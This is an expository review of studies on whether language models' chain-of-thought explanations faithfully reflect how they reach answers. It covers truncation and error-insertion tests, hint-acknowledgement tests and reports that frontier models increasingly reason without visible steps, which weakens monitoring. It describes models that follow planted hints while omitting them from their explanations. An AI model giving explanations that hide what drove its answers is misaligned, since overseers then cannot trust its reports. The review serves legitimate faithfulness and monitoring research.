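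Ai and colleagues provide the best evidence for a judge of GPQA reasoning. A human grader checked 100 of the GPQA Diamond outputs, and the kappa between the grader and the judge, Claude, was 0.90. Two humans who graded 50 outputs from across all the tasks had a kappa of 0.92. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and five experts on validity, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of people. For clear criteria like these, a good judge is about as reliable as another human grader.

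The remaining disagreements can still involve plain errors. In one medical calculation, the model computed a body mass index of 18.13 and then placed it within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, though its final result was correct. Claude passed the reasoning and the human grader failed it. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) finds similar leniency with students' handwritten work. Models graded fully correct solutions fairly reliably but were mildly generous with partial credit, and a grader matters most when an explanation is partly wrong.

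A judge may also be more reliable at ranking models than at grading single explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how models plan chemistry experiments. Two researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 traces, and on predictive reasoning the judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.92 with the other's. Averaging over many traces cancels out individual mistakes, so a high correlation between rankings does not show that the judge's verdict on one answer is reliable.

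Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than their agreement with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three model judges with three human annotators on human rights cases. When scoring how comprehensive the reasoning was, the judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). Since the humans barely agreed, their average is a poor standard, and the judges may be better than these correlations suggest. The result still shows why three matching verdicts, as in the Amazon study, can't replace a human check.

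### Valid explanations and checked proofs

None of these grades measures whether an explanation is faithful, because the judge sees only the text and the official solution. The judge would fail the model that named methyl cyclopentanone whether it had actually counted that molecule's oxygen atom or had recalled the answer from a similar question and made up the product afterwards.

Grades can occasionally give indirect evidence of how a model reached its answers. With LagKV compression, Qwen3-8B lacked a fully correct explanation on up to 94% of the GPQA Diamond questions, including all those it answered wrong, but it still answered at least 55% of those questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%. Unless most of the faults were trivial, something other than the written explanation was producing the answers, probably the surviving parts of the original trace. This inference relies on comparing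 many answers, so it couldn't identify which explanations were unfaithful.

In mathematics, a proof's validity can be fully checked without knowing how a model found it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. Unlike a model judge, the kernel applies exact rules and cannot be swayed by fluent prose.

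The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the conjecture, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, some written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof. The proof is valid even if Claude gives a completely false account of how it found it.

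People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A scientific explanation usually contains many points that people have to check in this way. In the potassium chlorate problem, software can confirm that the equations balance, but it can't determine from them which oxide of carbon forms, because that depends on the reaction conditions.

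## Altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Researchers test causal faithfulness, meaning whether a model's chain of thought helped to produce its answer, by altering the chain and having the model answer again. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the altered part. If it stays the same, the model could reach the answer without that part.

### Four ways to alter a chain

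In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests that later studies build on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, three of them on elementary or school science, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences.

For the gas cylinder question, a chain of that length might be: "At constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature. The temperature rises from 300 to 450 kelvin. The ratio is 1.5. The pressure therefore rises from 2 to 3 atmospheres."

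The early answering test cuts the chain short. The experimenter shows the model the question with none of these sentences, then with the first, then with the first two, and so on, and asks for an answer each time. If the model answers 3 atmospheres before it has any of the sentences, it did not need them to reach that answer.

In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, such as 600 kelvin instead of 450, and the tested model continues from there. If the tested model relies on this text, its answer will be 4 atmospheres. In an algebra example from the paper, the error led the model to 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

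Rewording a chain of thought tests whether the model stores useful information in its exact choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. A second model paraphrases the start of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model continues from the paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the start because the end of a chain almost always states the answer, which the model could copy.

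The remaining test replaces the whole chain of reasoning with dots, which give the model extra computation without any content. If dots raised accuracy as much as real sentences did, the improvement would not depend on the sentences' content.

### The area over the curve

For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original chain remained. Their score, the area over the curve, is the average gap between this curve and 100% over the length of the chain.

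Suppose that the answers from a four-sentence chain match 90% of the time with no sentences, 92% with one, 95% with two, 98% with three and 100% with all four. The gaps are 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 points. They average 5 points, so the score is 0.05. (Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area above them gives the same number.) A score of 0 means that the alterations never changed the answer, and a higher score means that the model relied more on the text. Results for six of the eight question sets were:

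| Question set | Subject | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 57 exam subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | School science, harder | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
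| ARC Easy | School science, easier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on all three science sets, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. These results are from 2023, on school-level questions, with a model far weaker than current ones.

For ARC Easy, the low figure follows from the accuracy alone. The model was wrong on 4% of questions without a chain and 4% with one. Its two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they could differ on at most 8% of questions. The same calculation gives limits of 22% on ARC Challenge and 34% on OpenBookQA, so the results there are more informative. They suggest that the model's answers to school science questions were usually determined before it wrote any reasoning.

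The AQuA figure also partly reflects the model's low accuracy without a chain. It got 28% of the five-option questions right, not far above chance, and a guess will often differ from a worked answer.

A model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming more accurate. The chain of thought raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score on both tests of this reliance. The reasoning must have changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones. Kurtulush found the same pattern on school science.

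On every set, inserting mistakes produced higher scores than cutting the chain short. A mistake pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a cut only removes support for the right one. The model also rewrites the rest of the chain after the mistake, choosing tokens partly at random, so it might sometimes have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

### Rewording and dots

Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy on nearly every question set. In one science example, the original said that light and sound "are both forms of energy that travel in waves", and the paraphrase called them "waves of energy". Changes like this would have destroyed any information hidden in the phrasing, so the model does not seem to have depended on it.

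Dots did not raise accuracy on any set and lowered it slightly on OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of a chain of thought. That conclusion may not hold for reasoning models, given Gekhman and colleagues' results from repeating "Let me think".

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, brought the method to 16 recent models and six tasks, including ARC Challenge. They deleted one sentence of the chain, gave the model the question with the remaining sentences, and recorded whether its answer changed. The proportion of deletions that changed the answer is the necessity of the steps. They also gave the model each sentence on its own, and called the proportion that recovered the original answer the sufficiency. The final score combines the two:

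score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If two of six sentences change the answer when deleted and one of the six is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. The published ARC Challenge results cover three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 2.4% | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 58.9% | 66.9% | 30.4% |

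Deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed Claude's answers to medical exam questions just as rarely, 1.7% of the time. By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty report that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a necessity of 74 to 88% on every task except the medical one. They conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative and that reinforcement learning makes it genuine.

The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. When o4-mini had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative and received a single sentence of its reasoning, its answer matched the original only 1.6% of the time. The prompt still contained the review, and random guessing would match half the time. Most likely, the model often returned no usable answer and the software counted this as a change. The paper describes a similar fault in another task, sorting news stories by topic, where an error in the program that read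 the answers had put Claude's necessity at 73%. Correcting the error lowered it to 3.5%.

Nemotron's result may have the same problem. Its accuracy of 58.9% on school science is far below what Kurtulush's older models achieved without reasoning. The other evidence for the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek trained those to imitate R1's traces, without reinforcement learning. The low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ARC Challenge are more credible, since missing answers would have raised them.

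The models may still have used their reasoning despite those figures, because a chain can contain the same information twice. If one sentence of the gas cylinder chain gives the temperatures in kelvin and another gives their ratio, the model can still get 3 atmospheres when either sentence is deleted. The last sentence also often states the answer, so the model can still copy it when an earlier sentence is deleted.

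Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a chain contained *k* independent routes to the answer, deleting a sentence would change the answer up to 1/*k* of the time. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then require about 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But this argument fails even with two routes. If either is enough on its own, deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and the necessity is zero.

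An experiment in the same paper supports the redundancy explanation. It used artificial reviews that contained either a single clue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Claude's necessity was 3% with a single clue and 35% with conflicting ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. A chain about a single clue can only repeat it, while conflicting clues give different sentences different information. Many school science questions also depend on one fact, so low necessity should be expected there even if the model uses its written reasoning.

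### Which earlier steps the model draws on

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure reliance between the steps as well as on the final answer. A capable model first maps the chain, marking which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then compare the tested model's probabilities for each step with and without parts of the preceding text. They call the influence of text outside the logical support *D*₁ and the influence of the supporting steps *D*₂, and define

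unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose the gas cylinder chain also contains a remark about the strength of steel. If the remark has 1 unit of influence on the final answer, and the temperatures and their ratio have 4 units, the answer's unfaithfulness is 1/5, or 20%. The second dimension, inefficiency, is the share of all this influence that goes into steps that do not lead to the answer.

The study covered five open-weight models, two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general questions that require linking several facts. None tested science. For Qwen3-30B, the largest model, unfaithfulness averaged 18% to 26% over whole chains but only 3% to 5% at the final answer. Between 31% and 55% of the influence went to steps that did not lead to the final answer. Removing those steps and having the model answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations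 of model and question set.

Neither measure was consistently related to correctness. For example, at the final answer, Qwen3-30B's wrong answers tended to be slightly more faithful than its right ones on mathematics, but less faithful on the general questions. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the steps that support it.

This measure can miss the case that Lanham and colleagues found most worrying, because it only divides up the influence that the written steps have on one another and on the answer. If a model knows the answer from the question alone, the steps may have almost no influence on the answer. The unfaithfulness score would still be close to zero if the little influence they had came entirely from the steps that should affect the answer.

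### Difficulty and model strength

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies on its written reasoning mainly when it cannot answer without it. To test this, they measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little from reasoning, probably because they could not reason well enough for it to help.

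Addition problems let the researchers control difficulty directly. The models added between 2 and 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models changed their answers less often on every version of the task, and a given model changed its answers less often on easier versions.

They suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. In science, this would mean a serious loss of accuracy, because a weaker model makes more mistakes in its steps, and an answer that follows from those steps will be wrong more often too. But a reader who checked the chemistry would have a better chance of finding out why the answer was wrong.

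Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of task difficulty by inserting errors into chains of reasoning that had led to right answers. They altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Their main model, Gemma-2-9B, then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on the written reasoning where it was less accurate.

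MMLU includes science, and its subjects all use the same four-option format and received the same kinds of error:

| MMLU subject | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| Conceptual physics | 68% | 27.0% |
| High-school chemistry | 69% | 30.6% |
| High-school physics | 67% | 35.2% |

The model was given about three altered chains per question, so the high-school physics figure comes from roughly 90 questions. That is too few to tell whether physics differs from chemistry, but the gap between physics and biology is too large to be chance. This gap fits both the earlier finding that written steps help most with calculation and the simpler explanation that biology was easier for Gemma. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

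The inserted error may not have caused all of the wrong answers. If the model originally guessed right, almost any disturbance could change its answer. By the guessing formula in the previous section, about 16% of Gemma's right answers in high-school physics were lucky guesses, compared with 5% in biology. Jia and Mu checked whether the model used the error in its later reasoning by measuring what share of the error's distinctive words reappeared there. On MMLU, the share was 3.8% in chains that ended in a wrong answer and 1.9% in chains where the model ignored the error. The difference is in the expected direction, but both percentages are tiny.

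Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. These figures understate how much the kind of error matters. On the same hard arithmetic problems, misleading sentences led to wrong answers 18.6% of the time, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time. The hardest level in the statistical model contained only altered numbers, so the model could not properly separate the effects of difficulty and kind of error.

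The link with difficulty also appears without that calculation. When Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of misleading sentence on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, each kind caused more wrong answers on the harder set. Two people also labelled a random sample of 60 continuations and found that the model went wrong 0% of the time on school mathematics, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. The automatic labels had given 44% for BIG-Bench Hard, so the effect of difficulty is probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

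Llama-3.1-8B was weaker than Gemma on all three sets and followed the errors more often on each. On MMLU it answered wrongly 62.8% of the time after an inserted error. This agrees with the 2023 comparison of model sizes. Whether a model needs written steps depends on how hard the question is for that model, so one model may need them for a physics problem that another can solve without them.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who reads chains of thought to catch mistakes. On easy questions the text has little effect on the answer, and on hard ones the model carries its errors through to the answer. The problem with hard questions seems less serious for science, because a student or researcher usually reads the chain after the model has finished, and a careful reader can trace a wrong step through to the answer.

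### Hard problems without written reasoning

As models improve, they can solve more problems without written steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. One of the changes is that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that the institute measured this with mathematics problems, and that the newest models solved much harder ones without written working than earlier models could. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same general trend in November 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

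This extends the 2023 result to much harder questions. Lanham and colleagues' model could add a few numbers or answer a school science question without its chain of thought, but needed it for algebra. If a current model can do competition-level mathematics without written steps, it can probably do many of the calculations in a physics or chemistry exam without them too. Deleting the steps would then leave those answers unchanged, even in the subjects where step-by-step prompts once raised scores the most.

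Ma and Hewitt's experiment with empty traces showed that written reasoning still matters for problems at the edge of a model's ability. None of the four studies of altered reasoning described here used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The closest thing to an early-answering test at that level is Guan and colleagues' experiment with shortened traces on GPQA Diamond, but it did not measure how often individual answers changed.

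### What an unchanged answer can mean

Altered reasoning is unusual input, so a model may respond to its strangeness more than to its content. In one example, Jia and Mu inserted a step claiming that the answer is "clearly B (Golgi apparatus)" because this is where cells produce energy. A model that had been correctly describing mitochondria would hardly ever write that. When they inserted similar claims into school mathematics problems, Llama stopped at once in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the claim as a final answer. They initially counted these cases as errors that the model had followed, but left them out of the main results.

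Defenders of editing a model's reasoning argue that models do encounter text they did not write, such as search results or another model's work. The experiment is therefore a good test of how models handle misleading material, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, in which the model writes every step itself. Cutting the reasoning short is less artificial because the remaining sentences are the model's own, although the model still has to answer at a point where it would normally have continued.

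A model may also correct an inserted error, so an unchanged answer doesn't always show that the model ignores its written reasoning. For example, the altered chain might give the temperature as 600 kelvin, and the model might then write that 177 °C is actually 450 kelvin and reach its original answer.

Repairs are easy to identify only when the written reasoning makes them explicit. For cases where the answer did not change, Jia and Mu had a judge model classify each error as repaired or ignored, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the version. Two human annotators agreed with each other far better, and they found that the judge had counted too many repairs under its main instructions. In many of those cases, the model had continued with correct reasoning without any mention of the error.

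The problem is greatest for reasoning models, which often check their own work. On MMLU, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer after an inserted error only 2.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for Gemma, although its ordinary accuracy was lower than Gemma's. It may have been better at repairing errors. But Jia and Mu altered only the explanation that followed the model's reasoning trace, so if the trace was still in the prompt, the model could have taken the correct reasoning from there.

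Written reasoning can accurately describe how a model reached its answer even when the answer did not depend on the text. A strong model might work out the ratio of 450 to 300 and multiply it by 2 before writing anything, then write down those steps. Every test in this section would show that the text was unnecessary, yet the explanation would be faithful. A model that had memorised the question and wrote the same sentences would produce the same results. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they had no independent way of knowing how their model reached its answers.

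Another method trains the model to forget what a step says. This leaves the text unchanged and so avoids giving the model unusual input, but it too measures only whether the answer depends on the step's content. To distinguish the model that calculated the answer from the one that remembered it, a researcher would have to check whether the ratio of 1.5 was present in the model's internal activity before it wrote the first sentence.

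## Planting a hint and checking whether the explanation mentions it

Editing a model's written reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it. In a hint test, the experimenter instead adds something to the prompt that should influence the answer. The experimenter then knows one cause of the answer in advance and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Suppose the gas cylinder question offers 3 atmospheres as option A and 13 atmospheres as option C. The experimenter asks the plain question, and the model picks A. The experimenter then asks again, adding that a physics professor favours C. If the model still picks A, the experimenter sets the case aside, because the hint did not change the answer. If the model switches to C, the experimenter reads the chain of thought and records whether it mentions the professor. The acknowledgement rate is

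rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint / all switched answers

A low rate means that the model often fails to mention a hint that the experimenter knows influenced its answer. The rest of the explanation may still be relevant to the answer, and omissions may be more or less common in ordinary use, where few people include an answer key with a chemistry question. The closest everyday case is probably a student who writes "I think it's C", or a researcher who mentions the result they expect.

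### The first tests

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of general reasoning tasks, and the chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options.

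Later researchers mostly wrote their hints in words, which a model can more easily repeat. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

### Twelve open-weight reasoning models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended Chen's test to 12 reasoning models from nine families, eleven of which have 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 MMLU questions and all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random and made all six hints point to it.

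Each of the five text hints cited a different source: a Stanford professor, the model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation, hidden metadata containing an answer key, an automated grading system, or a stolen answer key. The sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main analysis. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

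The models acknowledged the grading-system and stolen-key hints in nearly 80% of cases, the professor hint in 53.9%, and the hint about their own earlier answer in 35.5%. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out rule-breaking, while admitting to social pressure conflicts with their training to reason independently. The wording of the hints may be a simpler explanation. In the stolen-key hint, the model was told to use the information, but in the earlier-answer hint it was told to reason independently. A model that followed the second instruction would naturally write an argument that did not rely on its earlier answer.

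Some of the switches may also have been accidental, like the GPQA answers that the word "please" flipped. As a rough guide to how often this happens, reordering the options moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the chosen wrong option, while the hint about an earlier answer moved only 650. If 186 of those 650 switches were accidental, and none of their traces acknowledged the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

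Young writes that the paper reports separate acknowledgement rates for MMLU and GPQA, but the paper separates only the models' ordinary accuracy by benchmark. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 49.2% to 88.9%. The overall acknowledgement rates therefore include many science questions but don't show whether models acknowledge hints more or less often on them.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and final replies for telltale words such as "professor". They appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the standing instructions told every model to give its final answer as a single letter, which leaves no room to acknowledge a hint. The gap is therefore not evidence of concealment, though it still matters to someone who sees only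 the reply.

The hints described so far all pointed to wrong answers. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with either harmful or helpful hints. The model acknowledged strong harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. Yet the helpful hints did affect the model, which rechecked its answers less often when given one. If this holds for science, a model may say when it has followed a misleading remark but not when it has relied on a correct one.

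### Three counts of the same traces

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the same 10,276 traces produced three different acknowledgement rates. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave 74.4%. A combined method, which accepted any trace that the search had matched and sent the rest to a panel of three judge models, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every trace, gave 69.7%. The overall difference is moderate, but for some hints it is very large:

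| Hint | Switched answers | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(The paper also breaks down the phrase search by hint, but those figures imply an overall rate of about 82%, so they cannot be right if the 74.4% is.)

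The main reason is that the phrase search looks for a mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the trace relied on it. In one typical trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, the combined method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the combined method rejected.

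Claude's standard is closer to faithfulness as defined earlier. The model had picked another option before it saw the professor's opinion, so "I also arrive at B" is probably a poor account of how it chose B. But a mention may be enough for someone who mainly wants a warning, since a reader of that trace would know about the professor's opinion and could ask the question again without it. The combined method does not cleanly measure either standard, because it passes any trace with a matching phrase and the panel applies the stricter test only to the rest.

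The method also changes how the models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first with the combined method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rose from ninth to third. Without human labels, Young could not tell which method made fewer mistakes.

Published rates are therefore hard to compare. Claude's rate for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model, so the higher rate does not show that the model improved.

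### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues use results like Chen's to help argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. They were responding to the common practice of treating chains of thought as a way to interpret the model, which they estimate occurs in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used them. Besides hint tests, they cite silent corrections, such as a chain that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The written steps would not have led to the answer, so some other computation must have supplied the 13.

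Their definition of faithfulness requires that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they include all the relevant causes. The potassium chlorate run would fail because its oxygen calculation was wrong, even though it reported that calculation openly. Their recommendations are milder than the paper's title. They would keep chains of thought as a means of communication but would not rely on them as explanations without further checks, such as experiments on the model's internal activity.

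Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, they say, and that may include the hint. Their evidence is more relevant to science than most, because two of their three question sets, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, cover school science. They ran most of their tests on three small models, two versions of Llama and Google's Gemma-3-4B.

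They began by repeating the usual hint test. In almost every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not acknowledge the hint. Gemma switched to the professor's choice on 1,427 of 2,376 ARC-Easy questions and acknowledged the professor in 17% of those cases. When the hint was an answer key in hidden metadata, Gemma switched 2,282 answers, nearly all of them, and acknowledged the metadata in only 10. Two larger models did somewhat better on OpenBookQA, acknowledging the professor in about a third of their explanations.

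The judge model behind these figures was often wrong about individual explanations. When the researchers checked 100 by hand, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, that works out to 5 acknowledgements correctly found, 9 false alarms and 11 misses. The judge's total of 14 was still close to the 16 that people counted, so the overall rates are more reliable than the individual verdicts.

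### More samples, and the faithful@k measure

If a model leaves out the hint only because its explanation is short, then some of its other explanations for the same question should include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 replies to each hinted question and kept the *n* replies that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of these acknowledge the hint, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement in a random selection of *k* is

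faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. For example, if 10 of 100 replies acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%.

With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With hidden metadata, extra samples made little difference to any of the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, unlike metadata, as worth acknowledging.

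The rising scores are weak evidence for this, because faithful@k rises with *k* whenever a model sometimes acknowledges the hint, for whatever reason. Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of its single replies on ARC-Easy. If each reply independently had a 17% chance of doing so, faithful@16 would be about 95%. The same calculation for metadata, starting from 10 cases in 2,282, gives about 7%. The two curves may therefore reflect only how often the model acknowledges each hint in a single reply. The judge also wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11% of the explanations that had none, and at that rate 16 samples would usually include at least one false alarm.

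People normally read one reply, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for them. But an easy check based on the measure is to ask the question several times and see whether any reply mentions something in the prompt that should not have mattered.

### Unlearning a step

Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for the smaller Llama model.

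They also used Martin Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method, mentioned in the previous section. The experimenter trains the model to make one sentence of its reasoning less likely while disturbing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. For the gas cylinder, the sentence might be "pressure is proportional to absolute temperature". The retrained model then answers the question without a chain of thought. If its answer changes, the experimenter infers that the model was using the content of that sentence. An explanation counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. The test works only when the model originally gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

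With the professor hint, the smaller Llama passed this test on 54 of 83 usable explanations from ARC-Easy and 32 of 34 from OpenBookQA. Gemma passed on 239 of 711 from ARC-Easy and 25 of 191 from OpenBookQA.

Gemma's results are hardly better than chance might produce. The researchers chose Gemma's training settings so that unlearning a sentence left at least 95% of the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. If each round of unlearning accidentally changes 5% of answers, a five-sentence explanation has a 23% chance of passing by luck (1 − 0.95⁵). The smaller Llama's results are too high to be due to such accidental changes. At least in that model, the written reasoning seems to contain information the model uses, even when the reasoning leaves out the hint.

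### Tracing the hint's influence through the text

Causal mediation analysis separates two ways the professor's remark can change an answer. The remark may affect the answer directly, or it may change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer.

To separate them, the experimenter combines prompts and chains that did not originally belong together. Let *p*(prompt, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

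direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(plain prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(plain prompt, hinted chain) − p(plain prompt, original chain)

Suppose the model gives the answer "13 atmospheres" a probability of 5% with the plain prompt and its original chain. Adding the professor's remark but keeping that chain raises the probability to 20%, a direct effect of 15 points. Using the plain prompt with the chain the model wrote after seeing the remark raises it to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. In this case, most of the remark's influence comes through the chain.

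For the three small models, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on every question set, even when the explanation did not acknowledge the hint. With metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. The indirect effect may come partly from copying, because some chains state the answer and a model that receives one can repeat it.

Setting aside any copying, this is good evidence that the explanations help cause the answers, but it does not establish that they describe the causes correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model reaches the hinted option by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be clear of obstructions. A reader who knew about circuits could catch the mistake but would not learn from the explanation why the model made it.

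Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of an explanation can still be relevant when it leaves out the hint. But it is harder to accept that these explanations are merely incomplete, because in every case analyzed, the answer switched when the hint was added. The hint was therefore probably decisive, and an explanation that omits the decisive influence is unfaithful in the sense used here.

### Hints that take work to use

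METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints, such as a professor's opinion, are a poor test of faithfulness because a model can follow them without writing out any reasoning. If a model has to write out steps to use a hint, the hint should appear in the text.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange about a brainteaser in which Henry the donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. A colleague adds that the target answer is 4 more than the solution, so the clue points to 15 (3 + 8 + 4). METR gave the clues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, combined with mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

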